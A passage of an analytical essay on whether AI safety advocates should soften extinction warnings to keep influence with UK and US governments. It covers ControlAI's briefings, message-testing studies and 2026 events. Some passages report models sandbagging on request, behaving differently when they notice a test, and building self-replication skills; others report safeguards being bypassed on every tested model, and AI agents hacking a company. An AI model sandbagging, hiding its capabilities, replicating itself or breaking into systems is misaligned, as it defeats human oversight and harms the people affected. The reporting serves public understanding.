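The institute also supplied arguments based on measurement, which campaigners couldn't. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, officials credit the institute with putting hard numbers behind a discussion "often driven by speculation". This is a reasonable way to promote careful testing. But nobody can measure the probability of extinction as they can measure success on a hacking task, so a minister who contrasts numbers with speculation can more easily dismiss the gravest objection to acceleration. The contrast doesn't itself justify acceleration, and Clifford and the Prime Minister had already given their justification in January.

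### The complaint about the trends report

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI thinks the institute plays down extinction risk in more than its name. He argues that if its staff care mainly about extinction, it is bad that their trends report doesn't mention it. He applies the same standard to policy groups, and considers it dishonest for people who believe in extinction risk not to make that abundantly clear.

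He is right about the text. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The closest the report comes is a footnote, which cites the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk to support the claim that many experts take the worst case seriously. Readers have to look up the footnote to find out what the experts were worried about.

The institute still addressed the underlying danger, devoting one of its report's main sections to loss of control and including the subject in the executive summary. It warns that in the worst case, AI systems behaving in unintended ways could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", and it lists tracking the relevant abilities among its research priorities. The government's February 2025 list of risks covered only what people do with AI, so on this subject the institute went well beyond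 what its new name was meant to convey.

It gives results for two such abilities. The first is self-replication, in which a model copies itself without anyone asking it to. An AI that could do this across the internet would be hard to switch off. Researchers tested the skills involved separately, using simplified tasks such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying time on a cloud computer. On 11 of these tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The top score was 84 percent for obtaining computing power but only 46 percent for copying a model onto it. AISI judged that models of that generation were unlikely to manage the whole sequence in real conditions.

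The other ability is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test so that examiners underestimate it. Models could do this when researchers told them to. AISI then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for models reasoning about sandbagging unprompted, and found none. In a few cases, though, a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. AISI acknowledged that its monitor might miss some forms of sandbagging, and that detection may get harder as models improve.

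A minister who read all this would know that some of the abilities needed to escape human control were improving quickly. He wouldn't necessarily learn that many experts think such an escape could kill everyone, because the phrase "irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems" doesn't describe what would happen to people.

Whether this counts as muting depends on what the institute's staff believed, and Alfour offers no evidence about that. A government body doesn't have to publish its employees' private fears. The institute could also say that it was reporting test results, and it did warn readers not to treat them as a forecast. But it went beyond those results when it described a worst case and appealed to expert opinion. It could have added a sentence about what those experts had signed without running new tests or giving its own estimate. Alfour's criticism of that omission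 is fair, but it doesn't show that the institute hid the problem of control.

### What would have happened without them

Defenders of cooperation can reply that governments would have accelerated anyway. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, before any group could advise his new administration, and the British government announced its growth plan before it renamed its AI Safety Institute.

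They can also argue that if safety advisers stay away, officials will hear only from industry, which profits from faster development, and that measures such as screening orders for synthetic genetic material will lose some of their most persistent supporters. The White House's list shows how many companies and trade associations were eager to speak in favor of the plan.

The last part of the reply is that a testing body is valuable whatever its name. AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems and found a way around the safeguards of every one it examined. An expert needed ten minutes to find a method that reliably extracted forbidden answers about biological weapons and similar misuse from one model, and more than seven hours to find one for a model released six months later. Companies had added new layers of protection by then, and AISI works with them to find and fix weaknesses. Its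 published results don't show how much of the improvement was due to its help, but a government without such an institute would have to rely much more on what the companies chose to tell it. Testing helps campaigners too. One of Alfour's critics pointed out that an MP who supports ControlAI's campaign had relied heavily on Apollo Research's experiments in a speech about superintelligence.

The point about testing is the most convincing. The point about industry is weaker than it looks, since companies were going to advise the White House whether or not safety groups did, and adding a safety adviser doesn't keep anyone else out.

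The argument that acceleration would have happened anyway has two problems. First, it addresses only whether the government would have accelerated, while the charge that safety groups give the government political cover also concerns how much opposition it faced and how far it could go. Second, an adviser who says that her presence makes no difference to acceleration but a real difference to safety has to explain why officials would listen to her about safety and not about acceleration. She can explain this for measures that are easy for the government to adopt, but hardly for any that would slow development.

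The reply is weakest when many advisers reason this way at once. Suppose twenty safety groups advise a government, and the government can plausibly claim the field's support as long as at least ten stay. One group's departure will end that claim only if exactly nine of the other nineteen stay. If each of the others is equally likely to stay or leave, the chance of this is about 18 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance of staying, it falls to about 4 in a million.

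Each group can then truthfully say that its departure would almost certainly change nothing. But this is true only because the others are staying, often for the same reason. Together, the twenty groups decide whether the government can make its claim. The calculation also makes the argument look stronger than it is by treating their decisions as independent, when groups that share funders and friends might well follow the first one out.

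The same reasoning also reduces the benefit a group can claim from staying. If nineteen others are sending similar memos, the twentieth probably adds little new advice and little legitimacy. A group has a better reason to stay if it has something the others lack, such as a technical result or an official's trust.

Leaving together would have drawbacks, which would differ between the two countries. In Washington, officials made so little use of the nonprofits' approval in 2025 that withdrawing it would have removed little political cover. In London, the government relied on the institute as proof of its good intentions, and the institute could provide that cover because its work is good. A mass resignation would have embarrassed the government, but it would also have ended the testing, which is the best thing that cooperation has produced in either country.

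Short of leaving, an outside group can word its support so that it is hard to quote without the group's criticism. The White House could easily drop most of Anthropic's objections because the company had put them in separate sentences and sections from its support. It kept the reservation about catastrophic risks, which was in the same sentence as a promise to work with the administration. Kleinman's comment that the plan was "at best a start, but we need to go a lot further" would have been hard to trim into an endorsement.

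## What happened when lawmakers and the public were told plainly

The case for muting assumes that politicians would turn away from an adviser who told them AI could kill everyone. ControlAI has been testing this assumption in the British Parliament since late 2024. It tells members about the risk of extinction in the first meeting and asks them to say publicly that they take it seriously.

### The campaign in Parliament

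García Martínez, who leads this work, describes it in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She and her colleagues had no contacts in Parliament, so they sent cold emails, briefed whoever agreed to meet, and asked each politician to sign a short statement. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, and the politicians themselves attended all but 14. About 42 percent were with members of the House of Commons (MPs), 35 percent with members of the House of Lords (peers), and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

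The statement begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". When ControlAI first showed it to some MPs and staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits that at times she believed them. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. After that, support grew steadily with the number of briefings, and once 40 or 50 politicians had signed, they began introducing her to colleagues.

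lgonza and a co-author give the most detailed count in their assessment of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Among the politicians who had a meeting and hadn't already backed the campaign, about 48.5 percent did so afterwards. On its website, ControlAI gives only a rounded figure of over 100 supporters, but it names Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among them.

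Gabriel Alfour, who devised the approach, thinks these results show that most AI policy groups have misunderstood their problem. He divides the work into getting politicians' attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. In his view, other groups treat persuasion as the hard part, so they worry about respectability and the Overton window. He has found it the easiest part, because politicians care about staying alive as much as anyone else. But they lack information, and most of those he meets have never heard of superintelligence. He wants every group to mention extinction to politicians, and to put off discussing practical compromises until all politicians have heard about it.

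Alfour is right that the staffers' prediction was wrong. ControlAI's result is also better evidence than the endorsements Soares collected for his book, because the politicians signed publicly while in office and most were strangers to the campaign. But the 48.5 percent covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and those who ignored the email may well be less receptive.

The figures also suggest that many supporters signed without being briefed first. If all 160 meetings had been with politicians who had not yet signed, about 78 of them would have signed afterwards. The other nearly 50 of the 125 must have signed by email or before the briefing started. Some had probably heard about the campaign from colleagues they trusted. García Martínez hoped support would spread this way, but it makes the number of signatures a poor measure of how many politicians understand the risk.

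### What a signature is worth

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is easy for a politician to sign. It invites MPs and peers to add their names with "a quick email", and its wording is easy to accept. The sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, and the next one praises specialized AI for boosting growth, innovation and public services. The statement does assert that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but it asks only that Britain deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. As LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) points out, that promise was in Labour's manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep the party's promise to voters.

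The statement doesn't mention the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. So even this unusually blunt group appealed to growth and asked for less than it thinks necessary. Its staff still explained the extinction risk in the briefings, and García Martínez says they later argued for a ban as politicians came to understand the issue better.

In February 2026, a critic on an online forum counted only 35 of the 650 MPs in the Commons among the signatories, who then numbered 112. The critic picked five of the 35 at random and searched for what they had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the others, the critic found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok, and the effect of data centers on the climate. Even Lake didn't seem to treat AI as a priority. The critic also pointed to an Early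 Day Motion (a formal way for MPs to put an opinion on record) from 3 February that 33 MPs had signed, and concluded that 35 signatures are not very hard to get.

Alfour replied that he had set out to show the experts were wrong about the Overton window. He also said the critic had overlooked two debates in the House of Lords. The critic apologized for missing the debates but wasn't impressed by them, since the Lords debates several subjects every working day.

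Five MPs are too few to support a firm conclusion. If one of the five has spoken about superintelligence, the true share among all the MPs who signed could be anywhere from about 1 to 70 percent. A web search also misses what MPs say to ministers in private. But the critic was right that signatures alone can't support Alfour's claim that his approach clearly works better than what other groups do. Another commenter usefully distinguished signing a vague statement from passing a law that stops companies making a lot of money. Information may be enough to get a politician to sign a statement, but to vote for such a law they have to accept the argument behind it.

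### Other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author tried to judge the signatures by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that it had recruited supporters about as fast as any of them, with fewer advantages, and that donors should give it more money. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some of its staff founded. They also took their figures from ControlAI and let it comment on a draft. They disclose all of this, and they published enough detail for readers to redo the comparison.

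Six of the nine campaigns recruited MPs in a way that allows a rough annual rate.

| Campaign | What MPs did | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 | 1 year | 87 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| ControlAI | Signed the statement on AI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
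| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters | About 50 | 3 years | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 |

ControlAI and Zero Hour recruited MPs at about the same rate, though ControlAI looks much faster when peers and devolved politicians are included. García Martínez dates her first meetings to September 2024, three months before the start date used in the assessment. Counting from September would reduce ControlAI's rate to about 28 MPs a year.

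That is still a good result for such an unfamiliar subject. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and a cause that 61 percent of the public already supported, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

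Friends of the Earth got the law it wanted in three and a half years. It had more than 100 allied organizations, and some 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, but the assessment attributes only five to ten signatures to them. ControlAI has so far won its supporters mostly through briefings and has put little public pressure on them.

### From a statement to a bill

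Some of the supporters have done much more than sign. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a Lords debate by asking what the government planned to do about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and he thanked ControlAI for its support (transcript in Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it, though the Commons had not considered it by early May. By July another supporter, the Labour peer Luciana Berger, was leading a push for the government to formally recognize AI as a security threat (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

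On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. This time the request matched what the group believes. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain, restrict work leading up to it, and create criminal offenses with possible prison sentences. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

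Sobel's bill is very unlikely to pass. It is a private member's bill, meaning it was introduced by an individual member and not by the government. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. Members often introduce them to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Still, the bill is good evidence that politicians can discuss extinction. Before introducing it, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that experts had repeatedly warned of an extinction risk and that nobody would be able to control a superintelligence once it existed.

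The proposals use the language of security. The March amendment, quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The September definition is based on serious damage to British security from a system that can override human authorities. Because this wording names the danger, it gives a minister a reason to keep the ban when it becomes costly, which an appeal to exports does not.

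ControlAI was not the only cause of the change in Parliament. García Martínez herself mentions two others. Deepfakes became a political problem after new tools let people make sexualized images on a large scale, and AI was visibly advancing in everyday life. Some politicians might have asked about superintelligence without a briefing, though probably fewer and later.

### Ministers

Charbel's case for patience is about the few officials who can make decisions, whereas most of the people ControlAI briefed are backbenchers, who hold no government post. lgonza and the co-author searched official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, but only about one with ControlAI. The technology department, which leads on AI, held 314 meetings with the industry and none with ControlAI.

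The disclosures don't show that ministers avoid ControlAI because of what it says. ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, and there is no record of how often it asked to see a minister. The 530 meetings were also spread over more than 50 organizations, or about ten each. An opportunity-first government would want to meet those organizations however safety groups talked, because they build the systems and can offer investment. Many of them also pay professional lobbyists in addition to their own staff.

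Groups outside the industry had little access. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings at the technology department, while everyone outside the industry had 28 combined. Those 28 also had to cover groups that never mention extinction. Measuring how candor affects access would require comparing blunt safety groups with muted ones of similar size that asked for meetings equally often.

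The disclosures also omit meetings with special advisers, the political appointees who work closely with ministers. ControlAI says it has briefed the Prime Minister's office and presented a full draft bill there. Still, the figures suggest that a year of growing support among backbenchers had not brought ControlAI regular meetings with ministers by the end of 2025.

### Congress and the Center for AI Policy

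ControlAI has also started work in Washington. With little more than one full-time employee, it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. In Canada, a single employee met 100 lawmakers over a similar period, and several hearings on the risks of superintelligence followed. The Washington briefings show that congressional offices will meet a group that talks about extinction. But they are much weaker evidence of agreement than the British signatures, because an aide commits to nothing by taking a meeting.

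The Center for AI Policy had a longer record in Congress. It lobbied openly for what it called strong AI safety legislation, including licenses for advanced AI, independent audits and emergency powers. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, written by a former employee, reports that its staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides in two years. Offices accepted its edits to draft bills three times, and one of those edits gave a safety office wider powers. The Center also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. But the former employee writes that "we don't really know" whether this work had an impact.

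The Center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, estimated that a typical aide can spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. An adviser who uses that time to discuss fraud may not get another chance to mention extinction until the following year, but if she talks about extinction and the aide isn't convinced, she has lost her chance to win something smaller. The Center warned about catastrophe, but it also held briefings on education, cybersecurity and employment, and drafted narrower bills on matters such as whistleblower protection. Its record therefore doesn't clearly show how well leading with extinction works.

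The Center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Green-Lowe had warned that traditional donors would not fund it and that it would have to close within 30 days unless others did. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* also gave lack of funding as the reason.

The donors' reasons for refusing are less clear. The former employee first suspected that they opposed advocacy, and still argues that they favor research, saying that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. But several people who know the funders blamed the Center's shortcomings, and the former employee came to give that explanation more weight. The former employee admits that the Center hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early. These admissions are more believable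 because the former employee wants donors to spend more on advocacy and so has an incentive to blame them.

Candor may have contributed indirectly to the Center's closure. Some funders worried that advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue or use up policymakers' limited time, and an openly alarming message might have added to those worries. But the former employee describes them as doubts about advocacy in general, and one funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supported the Center several times. Neither insider's account suggests that congressional offices had stopped meeting its staff. Donors closed the Center, so its closure is very weak evidence about whether Congress can listen to talk of extinction.

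### What moves the public

Talking plainly to the public has produced less encouraging results. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, published a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. It measured how willing people were to act on various harms from AI after reading about them. Environmental damage scored highest on the index, at 100, and extinction scored lowest, at 14. Job losses scored 58 and harm to relationships scored 38.

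The index is probably relative, since the top harm scored exactly 100. If so, a score of 14 means that extinction moved people far less than environmental damage did, not that 14 percent of them were willing to act. The trial also measured action as well as intentions, and by the end more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure is an overall one, so it doesn't show how many people extinction alone would have persuaded to sign. The main limitation, which the lab listed in advance in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, is that messages that work in an experiment may not work in a real campaign.

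Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages in the United States and reached a similar conclusion. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 people 15 questions each. Each question showed four random messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Jobs did best overall, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. The researchers write in their abstract that it came last in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

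This method measures preferences between messages. A message scores about zero if people choose it as most compelling as often as they choose it as least compelling. Because every question has a winner and a loser, some theme has to finish last even if all six would move people to act. Respondents couldn't say that all or none of the messages would move them, and they didn't have to do anything afterwards. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw their own employment as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore bring out fewer campaigners than its score suggests.

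Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the poor result. People avoid reminders of death and become defensive when they get one. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

The researchers consider a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted nuclear war and helped change public opinion. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that millions still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is a good reply, but it weakens their first explanation, since the film also reminded viewers of death and still moved them. The larger obstacle for AI may be that people have nothing familiar to compare it with, which could change if they saw an AI system do serious damage. Both experiments took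 place before the alarm of summer and autumn 2026.

Extinction came low in both studies, but jobs came first in the American study and had a middling score in the British one. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test environmental harm. The studies also differ in country, method and wording, so campaigners should be wary of picking a winning message from either. The result for extinction is more reliable because it appeared in both.

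### Why belief and action come apart

ControlAI's signatures and these experiments measure different things. García Martínez wanted politicians to understand a danger and say so publicly, while the experiments tested which concerns would get ordinary people to act. A message can do one without the other, so the results don't contradict each other.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet people rank AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment, and very few search for information about AI and extinction. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 American and British participants, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms. That is evidence against Marcus's fear that talk of doom crowds out problems such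 as misinformation. The experiments also show that a message about extinction can change what people believe, even if it doesn't bring them out to protest.

Politicians can also do more with the belief. One interrupted García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask for practical steps, saying it was possible to "go home very aware and still not know what to do". Since then she has raised those steps earlier in the conversation. As part of the job, an MP can question a minister, speak in a debate or propose an amendment. Most voters have nothing comparable to do about superintelligence, but a proposed data center nearby gives them a planning decision to oppose. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against a data center in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The numbers aren't directly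 comparable, because marching takes more effort than signing, but the people in Pennsylvania had something specific to stop.

Lawmakers can also act in smaller numbers than a mass movement needs. About 7 percent of MPs, some 46 people, had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026. A mass movement would have failed if only 7 percent of the public had agreed with it and then done nothing, but 46 MPs are more than enough to sponsor an amendment, and a single MP can introduce a bill.

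The setting probably matters too. Respondents in the American study read a message of about a sentence, while politicians in a briefing could object, ask questions and come back to the subject later. García Martínez also chose her examples to suit each politician. Nobody has yet briefed members of the public this way and measured what they did afterwards, or shown MPs a one-line message and counted how many signed.

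The experiments therefore give an adviser little reason to leave extinction out of a private meeting with an official. They matter more to a group that needs large numbers of voters to put pressure on a government, as Friends of the Earth did. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that such a group campaign on jobs and children, hoping this will make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for rules that also reduce the gravest risks. That hope has some basis, because independent testing and incident reporting can serve both purposes.

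But voters who mobilize over children will want rules that protect children. A minister could satisfy them with age checks and restrictions on chatbots while companies continued to work on superintelligence. PauseAI failed to get artists who opposed generative AI interested in extinction risk, which suggests that people don't automatically move from one concern to the other. A campaign that wanted them to would have to explain the connection at some point, and the experiments didn't test whether people who joined over their children's safety would stay once they heard it.

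## What the alarm of 2026 showed about access and candor

In 2026 AI agents broke into another company's systems, and parts of the US government became alarmed. The year is therefore a test of both strategies, though only a partial one, because several things happened at once and private advice is hard for reporters to trace. If the defenders of access are right, alarmed officials should have called the safety advisers they already trusted, and the government should have adopted those advisers' measures. If the defenders of candor are right, politicians who had already heard the plain warning should have acted first, and people who started warning late should have met with disbelief.

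### Officials take fright

The alarm in the White House began in the spring, when Anthropic previewed its Mythos model and officials realized that people could use it for cyberattacks. One senior official called it a "red flashing light". Two Wall Street Journal reporters describe what followed in *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, in Hindustan Times. By May a White House team had spent months negotiating over more oversight and planned an executive order that would put AI models through an extended government review. Trump scrapped the order. Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, told others that David Sacks had persuaded him in a last-minute call. Sacks had left his post as AI czar in March to co-chair an advisory council, but he still had access to Trump.

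The decision surprised Wiles and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who worried about AI-led attacks on the banking system. At their urging, Trump later signed a slimmed-down order. As Sanger and Volz describe it, the order let developers volunteer new models for a 30-day safety review and left out open source models.

Over the following months Wiles, Bessent and other officials met almost daily to discuss the risks. Some aides were learning about AI as they went and asked people in the industry how it worked. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents, acting together, hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and officials began to worry about models that nobody could control. In August Demis Hassabis of Google was promoting an industry-funded body to set standards, similar to the one that oversees American brokerage firms. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk each told Trump they disliked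 the idea, partly because it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump didn't adopt it.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, and said neither company was acting responsibly. His post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. It became much more controversial when Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and added that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

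Members of Congress began responding the next day. The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes the reaction as broader than the one to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, led by Democrats with a smaller number of Republicans joining. The responses below also come from The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*, International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) and Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*.

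| Lawmaker | Response | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders, independent | AI's own builders admit that it could threaten humanity's future | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in AI development |
| Representative Greg Casar, Democrat | "This is an emergency" | Hearings and the same ban |
| Senator Ted Cruz, Republican | Coxon's posts were "highly concerning" | A law on catastrophic risks |
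| Representative Ted Lieu, Democrat | Coxon's post was "exhibit number 739" | His bill for an AI kill switch |
| Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Models are breaking out of labs while companies race ahead | Action by Congress |
| Senator Mark Kelly, Democrat | Washington "needs to wake up" | That it take the risk seriously |
| Representative Anna Paulina Luna, Republican | The House should meet about AI | A special session |
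| Representative Nathaniel Moran, Republican | Congress can't ignore "the realities of AI" | Nothing specific |

Few of them repeated the warning itself. Sanders did, and Cruz recalled asking Musk for the odds that AI destroys humanity and being told "10-20%". Most of the others endorsed the alarm without mentioning extinction. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), another House Democrat said that Congress should "act with urgency".

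Some of these responses fit the prediction that people who had already heard the warning would act. Lieu had signed a statement on extinction risk years before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Sanders had appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, the founder of the nonprofit Palisade Research, who had since decided that the field needed communicators more than further research. Cruz had spoken to Musk the year before. But politicians who agree to discuss extinction may already be more worried than their colleagues, so their earlier conversations may not be what moved them.

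In 2025 the Future of Life Institute had presented loss of control to the White House as a threat to the president's power. It took advantage of the alarm in 2026 by bringing Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to the same public conference in Washington on 15 September. According to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Casar won vigorous applause for proposing to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Trahan presented her bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte as one small step in a long sequence. She had spoken forcefully about AI when she joined in the alarm the week before, but she still made a modest request.

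Voters gave Congress only limited reason to go further. Eight in ten Americans supported regulation even if it slowed innovation, according to *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times. But shortly before the November elections, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted that voters still didn't rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

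### Trump's answer and the accord

When a reporter asked Trump about extinction on 10 September, he said he worried that America might fail to "win AI". On 14 September he wrote that the only regulation AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also called the risks a "hoax" and supporters of a slowdown "treasonists". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, thought AI companies should "self-police".

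On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead, as iDNES.cz reports in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

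The administration's AI task force met the six signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will monitor the alignment of their models. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

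The monitoring is meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". This is a real concession to the worry about control, and it goes beyond the concerns about exports and cyberattacks that many groups stressed in 2025. But the wording mostly describes what OpenAI's agents did in July. Companies can also leave a voluntary accord if it becomes burdensome.

The accord came with an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Gabriel Alfour had complained that most politicians he met had never heard of superintelligence. The word is now part of official titles, but Trump uses it for something America should win. If we measured a group's success by how often governments adopt its vocabulary, this would count as a success.

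### Whom the officials called

| Step | People who had a say | Left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Order scrapped in May | Industry executives, then Sacks | Whether any safety group saw a draft |
| Reduced order | Wiles and Bessent | Who chose the 30 days and left out open source |
| Near-daily meetings | Sam Altman, Anthropic executives, health officials | Whether nonprofits sent advice privately |
| Industry-funded regulator | Hassabis for it; Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk against | Whether Trump heard a safety argument for it |
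| Accord | The six companies | Whether any safety group influenced the terms |
| December meeting | The same companies | How much of the audits the public will see |

These events strongly support the claim that access changes decisions. One phone call helped stop an order that officials had worked on for months, and a few conversations stalled a regulator. Charbel thought three or four people might matter in a government. In this one, sometimes only Trump mattered, and senior officials who wanted more oversight could not rely on persuading him. Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the federal cybersecurity agency until June, told Sanger and Volz that officials feared "getting ahead of the president" and that executives' calls to Trump had changed or killed policies.

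But the people with this access were company heads and an investor. The executives who met Trump in the week of the accord had together given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects linked to him, according to an analysis by the advocacy group Public Citizen in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026). Safety nonprofits can't compete with donations of that size by giving governments useful advice.

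Anthropic's access is also hard to copy. Sacks accused it of fear-mongering in 2025, and it kept warning about the dangers, yet officials regularly called its executives the following year. They needed to talk to the company that had built the model they feared. Its candor evidently didn't stop those calls, but a group without a frontier model can't assume officials would treat it the same way.

The Journal's reporters name no safety group among the people officials consulted. They quote Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute as an observer, who said the administration was "still trying to figure out where it will land". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House in a public letter in early September to publish its voluntary security framework. People with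 good access don't usually ask for a document that way, though some of the organizations may have already seen the framework and wanted others to read it.

Insiders may still have had influence that the reporting missed. The reporters' sources talked about executives and officials, and the reporters could easily have missed a think tank's note to one of Bessent's aides. Muted advisers also have good reason not to publicize their work. But the defenders of access predicted that officials would call trusted safety advisers in a crisis. If that had been common, some sign of it should have appeared after months of near-daily meetings. Aides who had to learn the basics from the industry also don't seem to have had much help from safety groups beforehand.

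### How people received the warnings

Many people suspected Anthropic of having an ulterior motive. It was about to sell shares to the public, possibly at a valuation of $2 trillion, and observers widely took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Vance said that companies begging for regulation seemed "a bit of a Trojan horse". From the left, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that the companies' high spending might explain the call for a slowdown better than safety did. The suspicion lasted through Anthropic's share sale in November, which *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) called the culmination of a years-long campaign to rig the industry's rules. The same day, though, another conservative columnist wrote in PJ Media's *AI Companies Are Building Models They Barely Understand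 and Can't Control* (2026) that "we have no choice but to listen" when so many developers call their own models an existential threat.

The suspicion is most convincing about auditing. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI and now works for a group that evaluates AI models, observed in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the companies weren't asking for more oversight by the federal agency equipped to provide it. They proposed to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors. Harrison Rolfes, a market analyst, thinks the largest companies are creating barriers to smaller competitors and "using the safety as the reason".

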